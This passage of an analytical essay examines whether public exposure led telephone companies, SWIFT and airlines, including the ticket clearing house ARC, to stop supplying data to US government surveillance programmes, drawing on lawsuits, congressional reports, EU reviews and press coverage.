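The change for calls and emails did hamper the NSA considerably. Under the FISA court's new order for foreign targets, the number of phone numbers and email addresses under collection fell from 11,000 to 3,000, and the paperwork was too heavy to sustain. The Justice Department drove the change, not the companies, and its lawyers had begun serious work on it in June 2005, six months before the *Times* story, though publicity may have sped up their work.

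In 2004, while the programme was still secret, the NSA had also stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk because Justice Department lawyers decided that FISA prohibited it. The collection stopped from late March until a court authorised it in July, which was longer than any interruption the NSA Office of the Inspector General attributed to the newspaper stories.

| Company | Before the *Times* story | Afterwards |
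|---|---|---|
| A and B | Supplied calls, emails, call records and internet metadata | Continued; one asked for an order for call records; court orders covered everything by January 2007 |
| C | Supplied calls throughout, some call records in 2002–2003, and emails and internet metadata from April 2005 | Continued; court orders covered its supply by January 2007 |
| D | Supplied a few emails in 2003, then helped only under FISA | No return to the programme |
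| E and F | Agreed at first but never took part | No part in the programme |
| G | Wanted outside legal advice, so the NSA dropped it | No part in the programme |

### Hepting and the other lawsuits

Customers responded by suing telephone companies for taking part in the programme. According to EFF, *Hepting v. AT&T* was the first such lawsuit. By October 2007, more than forty were before a single federal court in northern California. The customers alleged that companies had helped the government intercept calls and internet messages, and had let it search millions of communications for patterns. Some asked the court to stop the companies from supplying records, and others sought damages.

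The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), a report on the bill that would eventually end the suits, put the total at stake in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Regulators in several states had also opened investigations into whether the companies had broken state privacy rules. The federal government sued officials in five states to stop the investigations, but in July 2007 the district court found that federal law did not bar them.

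Secrecy prevented the companies from defending themselves in these lawsuits, although under the cooperation argument it is supposed to protect them. The government used the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security, to keep secret whether any particular company had helped. A company with a valid court order or certification had a complete defence under the 1978 law, but could not use it without revealing the secret. Nor could a company that had refused to help prove that it had refused.

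### The case for retroactive immunity

The Bush administration asked Congress in April 2007 to protect the companies from liability. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed in October and proposed immunity for help companies had already given. It had read the letters and concluded that the companies had relied on them in good faith in the extraordinary months after the attacks. It took no position on whether the programme was legal.

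The committee also argued that the intelligence agencies could not get what they needed without private companies, which were facing huge claims for damages and a "current spotlight" on anyone who helped. It warned that companies "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests" in the future unless Congress protected them. It considered the possible loss of intelligence unacceptable.

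The full sentence is milder than this. The committee feared that companies would be unwilling to cooperate "without unnecessary court involvement and protracted litigation", and it expected the resulting delay to cause the loss. This is close to predicting that companies would start to require legal orders. Four Republican members, led by Christopher Bond, were blunter in a separate statement. If Congress let the companies suffer, they asked, "could we really blame a company for not wanting to help the next time"?

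Bond and his colleagues also considered an alternative to immunity, in which the government would pay any damages and the lawsuits would continue. They rejected it partly because a long case could hurt a company's reputation and share price even if the company won, and because it might reveal more secrets. The first reason concerns publicity, which immunity could reduce but not undo.

The committee had the letters, testimony from people involved in the programme and formal testimony from companies alleged to have taken part. Its published report names no company that had stopped helping or threatened to. The committee might have kept such an example classified, but it could have mentioned one without naming the company.

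### The opponents' reply

Senator Bill Nelson tried to remove the immunity from the bill. He accepted that companies might have acted in good faith, but said that the committee had received critical documents only 48 hours before the vote and needed more time. Russell Feingold and Ron Wyden voted against the whole bill. They wrote that nothing they had seen had convinced them that companies should have such sweeping protection.

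None of the three answered the prediction about future cooperation in these statements, but the 1978 law suggests an answer. A company that insisted on the court order or certification the law required would have nothing to fear from helping again. Lawsuits over the programme would then mainly discourage companies from helping without those documents, as the law was meant to do.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted much of this. It wrote that companies were uniquely able to insist on proper papers before they helped. To keep them insisting, it limited the immunity to the one programme and called the measure a one-time response. A sceptic could reply that companies that have seen Congress grant everyone immunity once may expect it to do so again.

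The 1978 law's protection also had a weakness. It was of little use to a company that could not tell a judge it had the papers, so even a scrupulous company faced years of litigation. The committee's bill included a way to show the papers to a court in secret in future cases. In March 2008 the House of Representatives passed a version that extended this approach to past cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House version would have allowed the papers to be presented to a court, with safeguards, while the Senate's version granted retroactive immunity.

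### What Congress granted and how the suits ended

Congress adopted the Senate's approach in the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The Act added section 802 to FISA, which requires a court to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certifies that the company meets one of several conditions. According to Willamette Law Online (2011), these cover help given under a court order, a national security letter (a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge) or a directive from the Attorney General. The Senate's bill had also covered companies that relied on written assurances about Bush's programme, and companies that had given no help. A dismissal therefore need not reveal whether the company had taken part.

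Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued the certifications as soon as the law passed, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Telecoms celebrate new year with end to TSP lawsuits*, and the government moved to dismiss the cases. The district court found AT&T immune. The customers appealed, arguing that Congress had given the Attorney General too much power and interfered with pending cases. In December 2011 the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the immunity. EFF notes that it did so partly because customers could still sue the government.

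Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the ruling disposed of 33 suits against companies including AT&T, Sprint Nextel and Verizon. The Obama administration had taken up the cooperation argument, saying that the suits should be dismissed to encourage companies to help fight terrorism, according to Fox Business' *Supreme Court won't review telecom immunity for surveillance*. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) declined to hear the case on 9 October 2012, without giving reasons.

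### Exposure, legal risk and the timing of the rescue

The companies had good reason to leave the programme between December 2005 and July 2008, when they faced bad publicity, hostile state regulators and claims for more money than they could pay. Yet the three that supplied most of the data stayed. So exposure by itself does not seem to have ended cooperation, although it did make one company insist on a court order.

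Legal risk is more likely than exposure itself to have reduced cooperation. It led Company F to refuse and Company C to demand a directive, and it probably explains why Company A or B wanted an order in 2006. Exposure made the risk much larger by giving customers something to sue over. But an order from the FISA court addressed the future risk even though the programme remained public knowledge, which suggests that the companies cared more about their legal position than about what the public knew.

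Selection bias limits what can be concluded from this case. By 2005 the most nervous companies had already dropped out, and A, B and C had worked with the NSA since before the attacks. Another group of companies might have reacted more strongly. Companies that the NSA would have approached in 2006 or 2007 may also have signalled that they were not interested, without anyone outside the agency hearing about it.

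For the existing arrangements, Congress did not remove the risk before the claim could be tested. After the *Times* story, the companies supplied call records without an order for five months, and calls and emails for thirteen. Both periods ended well before the administration sent its proposal to Congress in April 2007. The companies may have counted on the government to rescue them eventually, but they had no guarantee.

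There is stronger evidence that companies became reluctant to accept new requests, which was the Senate committee's concern. After a temporary surveillance law lapsed in February 2008, Mukasey and the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, told Congress that some companies had delayed or refused new requests because of the legal uncertainty. Soon afterwards officials said that the companies were cooperating again. This partly supports the committee's prediction, but the account comes from officials who were then pressing for immunity, and the hesitation followed a gap in the law more than two years after the exposure. In July Congress passed an Act that closed the gap. Section 702 of the Act also required companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, so their willingness no longer mattered for much of what the NSA wanted.

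## The SWIFT bank-transfer records, 2001 to the present

Within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began collecting records of international bank transfers from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT received subpoenas, so it was formally required to comply, whereas the NSA had told the telephone companies that taking part in its programme was voluntary.

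When *The New York Times* was preparing to reveal the programme in June 2006, senior officials warned its editors that bankers would stop cooperating. The case is unusually useful because this prediction came before the disclosure and can be compared with what followed. The *Times* published, and SWIFT kept supplying data. The United States lost access to part of the data for some months in 2010 because of a decision by the European Parliament, not SWIFT.

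### What the Treasury obtained

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not hold or move the money. Its messages can contain the names and account numbers of the people involved. In 2006 it handled more than 11 million transactions a day for 7,800 financial institutions, including nearly every large commercial bank. More than 2,200 organisations owned it, and the central banks of the major industrial countries oversaw it.

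*Bank Data Sifted in Secret by U.S. To Block Terror*, by Lichtblau and Risen, ended the program's secrecy and is the fullest account of its secret years. It draws on anonymous interviews with nearly 20 current and former officials and industry executives. A Wall Street executive had told a senior official about SWIFT's database. Intelligence officials wanted the data so much that they discussed letting the CIA get in covertly, but the Treasury preferred to approach SWIFT directly. If the CIA had gone ahead, SWIFT would not have known about the collection, and its willingness to cooperate would not have mattered until it found out.

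The Treasury's sanctions office issued broad administrative subpoenas, which let an agency demand records without going to a judge. It relied on a law that gives the President emergency powers over foreign transactions. Congress had restricted the government's access to bank records in 1978, but government lawyers decided after some debate that the restriction covered banks and not a messaging cooperative like SWIFT.

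One person close to the operation told Lichtblau and Risen, "At first, they got everything." Stuart Levey, the Treasury under secretary in charge, told the Los Angeles Times that SWIFT could not search its own records and that the Treasury had built a tool to do so (*U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data*). This may help explain why the subpoenas asked for messages in bulk instead of for named suspects. The records usually arrived several weeks late and did not show bank balances or routine domestic transactions such as cash withdrawals.

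The 25 directors of SWIFT and the central banks that oversaw it knew about the arrangement. Lichtblau and Risen could not establish whether the other banks on the network knew.

### SWIFT's doubts in 2003

SWIFT's executives worried about liability from the beginning, and one official said the subpoenas were meant to give the company some legal protection. By 2003 the executives were discussing whether to pull out of the programme. According to one government official, they feared the legal and financial risks if it were revealed.

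The administration invited SWIFT executives and some board members to Washington, where they met Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. SWIFT agreed to continue after the Americans promised tighter controls. SWIFT representatives would sit alongside the intelligence officials and could block any search they thought inappropriate. Some people at the CIA disliked this, but the Treasury considered it a necessary compromise.

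The programme also gained an outside auditor, who checked that searches were based on intelligence about suspected terrorists. The system logged every search, and analysts had to record the intelligence that justified it. Officials could not use the data to investigate tax fraud or drug trafficking.

The account of the near-withdrawal comes from unnamed officials. If it is right, it supports part of the cooperation argument, because a supplier seriously considered leaving for fear of exposure. But secrecy had not removed that fear, and the executives had reason to worry for as long as the programme lasted. They stayed only after some of the most senior people in Washington intervened and they got a right to veto searches.

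SWIFT considered leaving even though it was under subpoena. It told the *Times* that its participation had never been voluntary, while American officials regarded it as a willing partner. Both descriptions may be fair. SWIFT could not lawfully ignore a valid subpoena, but it could presumably have asked a court to narrow one that demanded millions of records. It could also change where it stored its messages. American subpoenas were effective partly because SWIFT kept a complete copy of its traffic in the United States.

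### What officials told the *Times*

The *Times* published its story online on the evening of 22 June 2006, and several other newspapers ran their own. President Bush called the disclosure "disgraceful", as PBS NewsHour reported in *President Bush Condemns Media Leak on Banking Records*. The House of Representatives voted 227 to 183 to condemn the publication of classified information.

Three days after the story appeared, the paper's executive editor, Bill Keller, answered his critics in *Letter From Bill Keller on The Times's Banking Records Report* (Keller, 2006). He wrote that he and his colleagues had given most weight to the worry that publicity would endanger the programme. Senior officials had mainly argued that international bankers "would stop cooperating, would resist" if the programme came to light.

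Keller found this puzzling because the bankers were legally obliged to supply the records under subpoena. They should also have little trouble defending the programme, he argued, if it was as lawful, effective and well protected against abuse as the administration said. He admitted it was too early to know what SWIFT would do, but he saw no sign yet of a backlash among bankers. He had heard the same prediction about telephone companies before the *Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless programme, and as far as he knew, the companies had not withdrawn.

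The official who pressed the point was John Snow, the Treasury Secretary, according to Smolkin (2006), in *Judgment Calls*, an article based on interviews with newspaper editors. Yet Snow did not mention bankers in his public reply, which FedSmith reprinted as *Letter to New York Times from Treasury Secretary*. He wrote that the *Times* had undermined a highly successful programme and alerted terrorists to the way the government tracked their money. He was especially angry that Keller had called the administration's efforts "half-hearted". (Keller had used the phrase more narrowly, about the argument that terrorists would change their tactics.)

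The account of the prediction therefore comes from Keller, an editor who had just rejected it and had an interest in making it look weak. But Snow wrote to correct Keller and did not dispute this part of his account, which suggests that it was roughly accurate. Officials had done much the same in 1975, when they warned privately that companies would stop helping but gave other reasons in writing. In 2006 Snow also had a practical reason for silence once the story was out, because a public warning from the Treasury Secretary that bankers were about to stop cooperating could have encouraged them to do so.

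### From the newspaper story to the vote in Strasbourg

SWIFT's chairman, deputy chairman and chief executive defended its actions in *Following recent press coverage, Chairman, Deputy Chairman and CEO provide statement*, telling the banks that use the network that it had a long history of cooperating with authorities, going back to the 1990s. SWIFT told the *Times* that it had complied with all applicable laws and had over time narrowed what it gave the Americans.

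SWIFT's trouble came from European governments and regulators. Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one* notes that the Belgian government was concerned that the Americans had obtained the data without a Belgian judge's authorisation. Two data-protection opinions, one from Belgium's Data Privacy Commission, also went against the company. SWIFT rejected both and complained that it was caught between Belgian privacy law and American counter-terrorism law. On 13 December 2006 the Belgian public prosecutor announced that he would not take legal action. SWIFT wanted a more lasting solution and supported calls for talks between Europe and the United States.

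In October Byron Calame, the public editor of the *Times*, changed his mind and decided that the paper should not have published the story, because the programme appeared to be legal in the United States and nobody had shown that anyone's data had been misused. SWIFT publicised his reversal in a statement, *Says no evidence of abuse of private data is a key reason*. A company that wanted an excuse to leave the programme would be unlikely to have done this. SWIFT seems to have disliked the publicity but supported the programme.

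For three and a half years after the disclosure, SWIFT kept all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so the Treasury could still demand the American copy. On 1 January 2010 SWIFT introduced a new system with separate European and American zones, and the European Union and the United States concluded that the programme needed an international agreement to continue as before. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives this history, referring to SWIFT only as the "Designated Provider".

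The Commission gives no reason for the redesign. Exposure may well have contributed, since moving European messages out of American reach would have been a sensible answer to the data-protection complaints. But a company that carries this much traffic can also have technical and commercial reasons for rebuilding its network, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole change to the newspaper stories or to assume that SWIFT made it to resist the Treasury.

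In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected the first agreement, which would have let American authorities keep using financial data stored in Europe. The Heritage Foundation pointed out in *The EU–U.S. Counterterrorism Relationship* that the Parliament had only recently gained the powers it used, under the Lisbon Treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2011) described data privacy as a continuing obstacle to counter-terrorism cooperation with the EU.

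The vote halted the data-sharing that officials had expected the bankers to end. Five months later, *Protecting Lives and Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, still discussed the need to restore it. The Parliament approved a revised agreement on 8 July, and it came into force on 1 August. The United States was therefore without the European data for between five and six months after the vote, or possibly for seven if the gap began with the new system in January. It could presumably still subpoena data from the American zone. Years later, in The Hill's *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks*, an official of the US privacy oversight board still described much of the programme's SWIFT data as coming from American sources.

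### How the agreement works

Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury sends a request for European data, normally once a month, and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible and that the Treasury has justified it. If Europol approves, the agreement authorises and requires SWIFT to hand over the data. This gives SWIFT a legal basis in Europe for supplying messages that it previously supplied under American law alone.

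Analysts at the Treasury may search the messages only for people or organisations with a link to terrorism or its financing. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and the European Commission can question a search or block it as it happens. The Treasury must delete messages within five years unless an analyst has extracted them. In 2020 it discovered that a copy of older data, which analysts could not have searched, had survived by mistake during a storage upgrade. It deleted the copy a week later in front of the auditors.

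European authorities can also ask the Treasury to run searches for them, and joint reviews by EU and American officials show that they have done so increasingly often. The monthly rates in the last column are the number of requests divided by the number of months in each period.

| Joint review | Months covered | European requests for searches | Requests per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First, 2011 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
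| Second, 2012 | 20 | 94 | 4.7 |
| Third, 2014 | 17 | 70 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, 2016 | 22 | 192 | 8.7 |
| Fifth, 2019 | 35 | 402 | 11.5 |
| Sixth, 2022 | 36 | 508 | 14.1 |

The sixth review covers the three years to November 2021. American analysts made 29,807 searches, or 828 a month, down from 1,115 a month in the previous period. The Commission attributed part of the fall to staff working from home during the pandemic. SWIFT supplied slightly more messages than before, mainly because more of the relevant traffic passed through its system. It told the reviewers that it had had no problems with the transfers.

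Searches for European authorities produced 47,845 leads, down from 70,439 in the previous period, and the Treasury volunteered another 10,884. Together these make up the "more than 58,000" leads reported in Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. A lead is only information that investigators might use, and the Treasury complained that European authorities often didn't tell it whether leads had helped. The Commission was convinced of the programme's value, but relied on examples from the Treasury, Europol and member states, some of them classified. In 2006 the Los Angeles Times quoted current and former American officials who thought the programme only marginally successful against Al Qaeda.

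The programme was still operating in 2022. The public evidence for later years is thinner. Europol's planning document for 2026–2028 lists the programme among its abbreviations, which suggests that it continues but does not prove that data are still being transferred.

Much of the programme is still secret. The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they could read some documents only at the Treasury. The Treasury will not publish detailed figures on the volume of messages, because it thinks terrorists could use them to work out which message types and regions to avoid. That concern is a reason to keep operational details secret, but it does not support the claim that SWIFT would leave the programme if people knew it existed.

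Europeans have also wanted to know whether American agencies take SWIFT's data in other ways. In consultations under the agreement, the Treasury assured the EU that since August 2010 no part of the US government had collected payment messages from SWIFT in the EU outside the agreed procedure, and it repeated this assurance during the sixth review. SWIFT would not have stopped cooperating over collection it didn't know about, so its continued cooperation is not evidence that no such collection took place.

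In late 2020, the chair of the US privacy oversight board published a vigorous defence of the programme. The chair of the EU's data-protection board responded with a letter that called the five-year retention of data "very problematic" and asked for a review of the whole agreement. Propp, writing in *Lawfare*, worried that the American chair's publicity could endanger the programme. Like the Parliament's vote, this threat came from European institutions, and there was no suggestion that SWIFT wanted to stop cooperating. The agreement was still in force when the sixth review appeared two years later.

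### How far the officials were right

SWIFT kept supplying data after the public found out, so any prediction that exposure would make it stop was wrong. This does not show that SWIFT remained willing, because a reluctant company might also have complied with the legal demands it faced. Until the end of 2009, it faced American subpoenas for a complete set of messages stored in the United States, and since August 2010 the agreement has required it to supply European data too.

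Apart from supplying data, SWIFT defended the programme in public, disputed the regulators' opinions and publicised the view of the *Times*'s own ombudsman that the story was a mistake. It could have used the regulators' opinions to challenge the subpoenas, but there is no sign that it did. The 2010 redesign would suggest reluctance to cooperate if it was meant to keep data from the Americans, but its purpose is uncertain. On balance, SWIFT seems to have wanted legal cover rather than a way out of the programme.

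Keller's reply about subpoenas was sound while SWIFT kept a copy of its European messages in the United States. Once it stopped, its legal duty under American law was no longer enough to secure all the data. His second reply was only partly right, because SWIFT did defend the programme but failed to persuade data-protection authorities or, in 2010, the European Parliament. Keller and the officials he argued with both concentrated on the bankers, but European institutions turned out to be a greater obstacle.

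Exposure hurt the United States even though SWIFT kept cooperating, most clearly through the loss of European data for several months in 2010. Much of that loss can reasonably be attributed to the disclosure, because the European Parliament could not have voted openly on a secret programme, but it also required the new storage system and the Lisbon Treaty. The Treasury also had to negotiate twice and accept a continuing role for Europol, which takes about two days to check each request.

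The harm done by the limits on the data is harder to estimate. In its own evaluation during the sixth review period, the Treasury recommended dropping two types of message and three jurisdictions that had been of little use, while adding three others. The overseers blocked 114 searches, roughly one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. Neither figure is a sign of serious damage. SWIFT's representatives had been able to block searches since 2003, long before the public knew about the program, so some of these controls would have existed anyway. Many people would also see deleting old records and rejecting careless searches as improvements.

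The United States also gained something. SWIFT had considered leaving the programme while it was secret because it feared the consequences of exposure. By 2010 the exposure had already happened, and SWIFT could point to a published agreement. No one can know whether the programme would have lasted as long if it had stayed secret. One former official told the *Times* that he had expected the original arrangement to have "a limited shelf life".

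SWIFT's market position makes it a fairly favorable case for anyone who doubts that exposure makes firms stop cooperating. Banks worldwide depended on its network, and many of them owned it, so few could take their business elsewhere in protest. A company whose customers could quickly switch to a competitor would have had more to fear from the same publicity.

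## Airline passenger records, 2003 and 2025

Unlike SWIFT, American airlines after 2001 could refuse to give passenger records to the government, and angry passengers could switch to a competitor. When the public learned in September 2003 that JetBlue had handed records to a defence contractor, JetBlue pulled out of a government screening project within weeks, and other airlines also declined to supply data voluntarily. The government eventually got the records by ordering the airlines to supply them. In 2025 a company owned by airlines stopped selling ticket records to federal agencies after months of press reports and pressure from Congress. The argument that exposure makes firms stop cooperating fits these withdrawals better than it fits anything the telephone companies or SWIFT did.

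### JetBlue and the defence contractor

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Torch Concepts, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, offered the Pentagon a way to analyse the personal characteristics of visitors to military bases and predict which of them were dangerous. It became a subcontractor in March 2002 and needed a large database to test its idea. Federal agencies gave it no data, and American Airlines and Delta turned it down. According to the DHS Privacy Office's *Report to the Public on Events Surrounding jetBlue Data Transfer* (2004), at least one airline told Torch that it would share data only if the Department of Transportation or the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) approved.

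TSA officials agreed to help. On 30 July 2002 a fairly new employee sent JetBlue a written request for passenger data, apparently without approval from senior officials. In September JetBlue's contractor Acxiom, a data broker, gave Torch five million records on more than 1.5 million passengers. The records included names, addresses, telephone numbers and some travel details. Torch does not seem to have paid for them, though it separately bought information from Acxiom on the passengers' incomes, jobs and Social Security numbers.

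The privacy office concluded that JetBlue would probably not have supplied the data without the TSA's involvement. Like the telegraph companies in 1945, the airlines wanted official approval before they would help, and JetBlue accepted a letter with no legal force as sufficient.

Torch presented its results at a conference in spring 2003. One slide showed a passenger's addresses and Social Security numbers, apparently without the name. That September, campaigners found the slides on the internet. They were opposing JetBlue's part in a separate project, CAPPS II, a computer system the TSA planned to use to give every airline passenger a risk score. Wired News then reported the transfer to Torch.

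David Neeleman, JetBlue's chief executive, said he had not known of the transfer when it happened and admitted it broke the airline's privacy policy. "This was a mistake on our part," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *JetBlue Gives Away Data on Passengers*. Field reported that thousands of passengers complained to the airline. A civil liberties group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and two groups of passengers filed class actions. Hundreds of JetBlue passengers asked the TSA whether it had their records too.

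JetBlue announced that it would not help test CAPPS II, a TSA project. It had wanted to take part, partly because it believed the existing screening system picked out its customers for extra searches unusually often. The exposed records had gone to the Pentagon's contractor for separate work on base security, but the exposure led JetBlue to refuse to help the TSA.

Besides exposure, JetBlue's privacy policy was an obstacle to its participation. TSA employees had realised during 2003 that the policy ruled out sharing data for the tests, so JetBlue would have had to change it first. The exposure in September made it much harder to do that quietly.

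### Whether other airlines held back

The best evidence comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (February 2004) found that CAPPS II was behind schedule largely because airlines would not supply passenger data for testing. The TSA estimated that it needed 1.5 million passenger records to test the system under heavy use, which it had planned to do by August 2003. It approached two airlines and a reservation company. One airline agreed but then withdrew because of bad publicity, and much the same happened with the other two firms.

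The GAO didn't name the three airlines, but JetBlue and Delta both fit the description. *TSA May Order Airlines to Share Data* (Mark, 2003) reports that Delta had agreed to take part but withdrew after fierce criticism over privacy. The TSA had named Delta as a test participant in the spring, which angered many of its customers and the managers who book travel for large companies. Delta seems to have left before the JetBlue story broke. Publicity about a planned test was enough to make Delta withdraw, so the discovery of JetBlue's secret transfer can't explain all of the airlines' reluctance.

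Exposure probably explains some of the airlines' reluctance to share passenger data. Business Travel News' *Data Demands JetBlue Ado Crimps CAPPS II*, published a few weeks after the JetBlue story broke, reported that airlines were nervous about being identified as voluntary collaborators. Several insisted that they had only held discussions with officials and would not hand over passenger data unless CAPPS II became law. One telephone company made a similar move privately in 2006, when it switched from voluntary cooperation to legal orders. The chief executive of ATA Airlines, which flew many charters for the military, said that his company "absolutely would cooperate". The other airlines also had reason to stay on good terms with the government, which had given the industry financial relief twice in two years.

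Without airline data, the TSA tested CAPPS II's search tools on 32 simulated records based on the itineraries of its own employees and contractors. It had planned to have the system ready to operate with one airline by November 2003, but by the time of the GAO's report it could no longer give a date.

The GAO relied partly on TSA officials, who were considering a rule to force airlines to supply data and so had a reason to stress how little they could get by asking. The TSA was also an unreliable source on what data it already had. In 2004 it emerged that several airlines and reservation companies had supplied passenger data before the outcry. The table shows some of these transfers, as described in Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *More airlines gave passenger data to government for background checks*, The Washington Times (2004) and the privacy office's report.

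| Date | Supplier | Recipient | Amount | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | Delta | Secret Service, for the Winter Olympics | Not stated | June 2004 |
| Mid-2002 | American, through a vendor | Four companies working with the government | 1.2 million itineraries | April 2004 |
| September 2002 | JetBlue, through Acxiom | Torch Concepts | 5 million records | September 2003 |
| Spring 2003 | JetBlue | TSA | Not stated | June 2004 |
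| May 2003 | Sabre, a reservation company | TSA | One computer disk | June 2004 |

In March 2005 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general counted 14 transfers of passenger records, involving six airlines, in which the TSA had a role between February 2002 and June 2003. CBS News' *Airline Passenger Privacy Betrayed* puts the total at at least 12 million records, while Singel (2005), in *TSA Work Sloppy, but Not Illegal*, puts it at more than 20 million. The inspector general also found that a TSA spokesman had incorrectly told a reporter in September 2003 that the agency had tested passenger screening only on fake data.

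These findings make the change in the airlines' behaviour look larger, because airlines that had quietly supplied millions of records would not openly supply the 1.5 million that the TSA needed. But the last transfer on the inspector general's list was about three months before the JetBlue story, so the timing does not clearly link the change to that exposure.

The later disclosures also show that a firm's public denial is weak evidence that it didn't cooperate. Northwest and JetBlue both denied in autumn 2003 that they had given passenger records to government agencies for similar testing, and confirmed the following year that they had supplied millions. Galileo, a reservation company, said in October 2003 that it had provided no booking information for CAPPS II. Government Executive's *More airlines than thought shared sensitive passenger data* (2004) reported that the TSA's acting head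 told Congress in June 2004 that companies working on the system had collected data on passengers who booked through Galileo. They may have got it without Galileo's knowledge. The GAO's finding that airlines were refusing is more convincing than the airlines' own statements, because the TSA was missing its deadlines for lack of data.

### The order of November 2004

About a week after the JetBlue story, James Loy, then the head of the TSA, threatened to issue a security directive compelling the airlines to cooperate if none volunteered. The agency did not act on the threat for more than a year. In the meantime, the Department of Homeland Security cancelled CAPPS II, partly because of privacy concerns. *Airlines Told to Turn Over Passenger Data*, an Associated Press report by Miller, puts the system's cost at $103 million and also mentions technical problems.

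Its replacement, Secure Flight, would compare passengers' names with lists of known or suspected terrorists. The TSA still needed real records to test it, and this time Congress had given the agency the authority to demand them. In September 2004 the TSA published a draft order and invited comments for 30 days. The agency's head pointed out in a DHS press release that the law did not require this.

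The final order came on 15 November. It gave 72 airlines until 23 November to hand over their records of domestic flights in June 2004, which covered about 50 million passengers, according to Government Executive's *TSA orders airlines to turn over passenger records* (2004). *Airlines Cough Up Passenger Data*, a news report reposted by duckdaotsu (2004), says that the airlines had questioned the order on privacy grounds but all complied. A later TSA notice (2005) confirms that airlines supplied records in response but does not state how many did.

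The government thus openly obtained data on far more people than it had hoped to get from volunteer airlines. Airlines that had been afraid to be seen helping voluntarily were apparently willing to comply publicly with an order. The outcry still delayed the data, which arrived about fifteen months after the TSA had planned to test CAPPS II.

The government would probably have compelled airlines to take part anyway. A TSA spokesperson had said in autumn 2003 that every airline would eventually have to join the finished system. Because the airlines refused to cooperate, the agency needed legal force for the tests as well. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring the TSA to take over passenger screening, and the TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008) set out the permanent rules.

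### The ticket clearing house

In the second case, airlines sold passenger records through an intermediary, the Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC), which processes payments between travel agencies and airlines. Nine carriers own ARC, including American, Delta, United and JetBlue. ARC receives the details of every booking made through more than 12,800 travel agencies, including websites such as Expedia. After the 2001 attacks, it set up the Travel Intelligence Program, which gave government agencies access to this information.

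By 2025 the database held five billion ticket records from more than 270 airlines, according to 404 Media's *Airlines Sell 5 Billion Plane Ticket Records to the Government*. Agencies could search it by name or credit card number without a judge's approval. Documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission show that ARC could also send daily reports on tickets bought by people on an agency's list. ARC's customers included the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

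The programme became widely known in 2025. The Lever, a news site, reported that ICE had bought the data. In June, the technology news site 404 Media published contract documents from Customs and Border Protection. The agency said it needed the records to help state and local police follow people of interest. According to 404 Media's *Airlines Don't Want You to Know They Sold Your Flight Data*, the documents also showed that ARC told agencies not to reveal where the data came from.

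That instruction is unusually direct evidence for one part of the cooperation argument, the prediction that a firm will dislike publicity. Such predictions usually come from officials, who may have their own reasons for secrecy. Here the firm itself asked its government customers to stay silent, and it had apparently not told passengers that it was selling their records.

ARC at first kept selling the records and defended the programme. It said the programme was a response to the 2001 attacks, had bipartisan support, and had probably helped to catch human traffickers, drug traffickers and terrorists. Members of both parties in Congress pressed for an end to the sales. In November, Senators Ron Wyden and Cynthia Lummis and two members of the House wrote to the heads of the nine airlines, revealing that the tax authority had searched the records without a warrant.

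ARC's chief executive, Lauri Reishus, replied that the company had told its customers on 12 November, some days before the letter, that the programme would end that year. She said a review had found the programme "no longer aligned with ARC's core goals of serving the travel industry", according to 404 Media's *Airlines Will Shut Down Program That Sold Your Flights Records to Government* (2025). Wyden credited pressure from Congress with ending the programme.

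The letter cannot have caused the decision, but Reishus's explanation is not very convincing on its own. The programme had presumably fitted ARC's goals for more than twenty years, yet the company dropped it within months of the first detailed reports. The choice may have been easier because the sales seem to have been a minor part of the business. In an email that Migrant Insider obtained (*Airlines Will Stop Selling Passenger Data to ICE*), Reishus referred to "the small number of government TIP customers".

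### Whether the sales ended, and what agencies had instead

The programme probably ended. In early December 2025, Papers, Please!'s *Airlines Reporting Corp. says it’s ending sales of ticket data to police* still described the closure as a plan. In 2026, 404 Media's *The SEC Bought Airline Data to Monitor Flights Worldwide* stated that ARC had stopped selling ticket records. 404 Media had exposed the programme, so it had good reason to report any continued sales. But no public audit or agency statement has confirmed the closure.

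None of the published accounts identifies a replacement. The simplest substitute is a legal demand to the airline. The lawmakers pointed out that agencies already needed a subpoena or court order for tickets bought directly from airlines, because ARC had only travel agencies' bookings, about half of the total. If agencies now use legal orders for those bookings too, the closure has in effect moved the government to legal orders, even though ARC only withdrew.

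ICE also had a formal agreement with the TSA, in place since May 2025, to receive passenger information from Secure Flight, according to Truthout's *Documents Show TSA Shares Passengers’ Personal Information With ICE*. By February 2026 the TSA had provided records on more than 31,000 travellers, and ICE had used TSA data to arrest more than 800 people, according to a Reuters investigation reported in Straight Arrow News' *TSA was built to stop terrorists. Now it’s helping deport immigrants*.

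The agreement began about six months before ARC told its customers that it was closing the programme, so it was not a response to the closure, but it reduced what ICE stood to lose. Airlines cannot opt out of Secure Flight, though they can tell a company they own to stop selling records. Secure Flight does not fully replace ARC's database, because it covers only flights within, to, from and over the United States, while ARC's data also included journeys between foreign countries.

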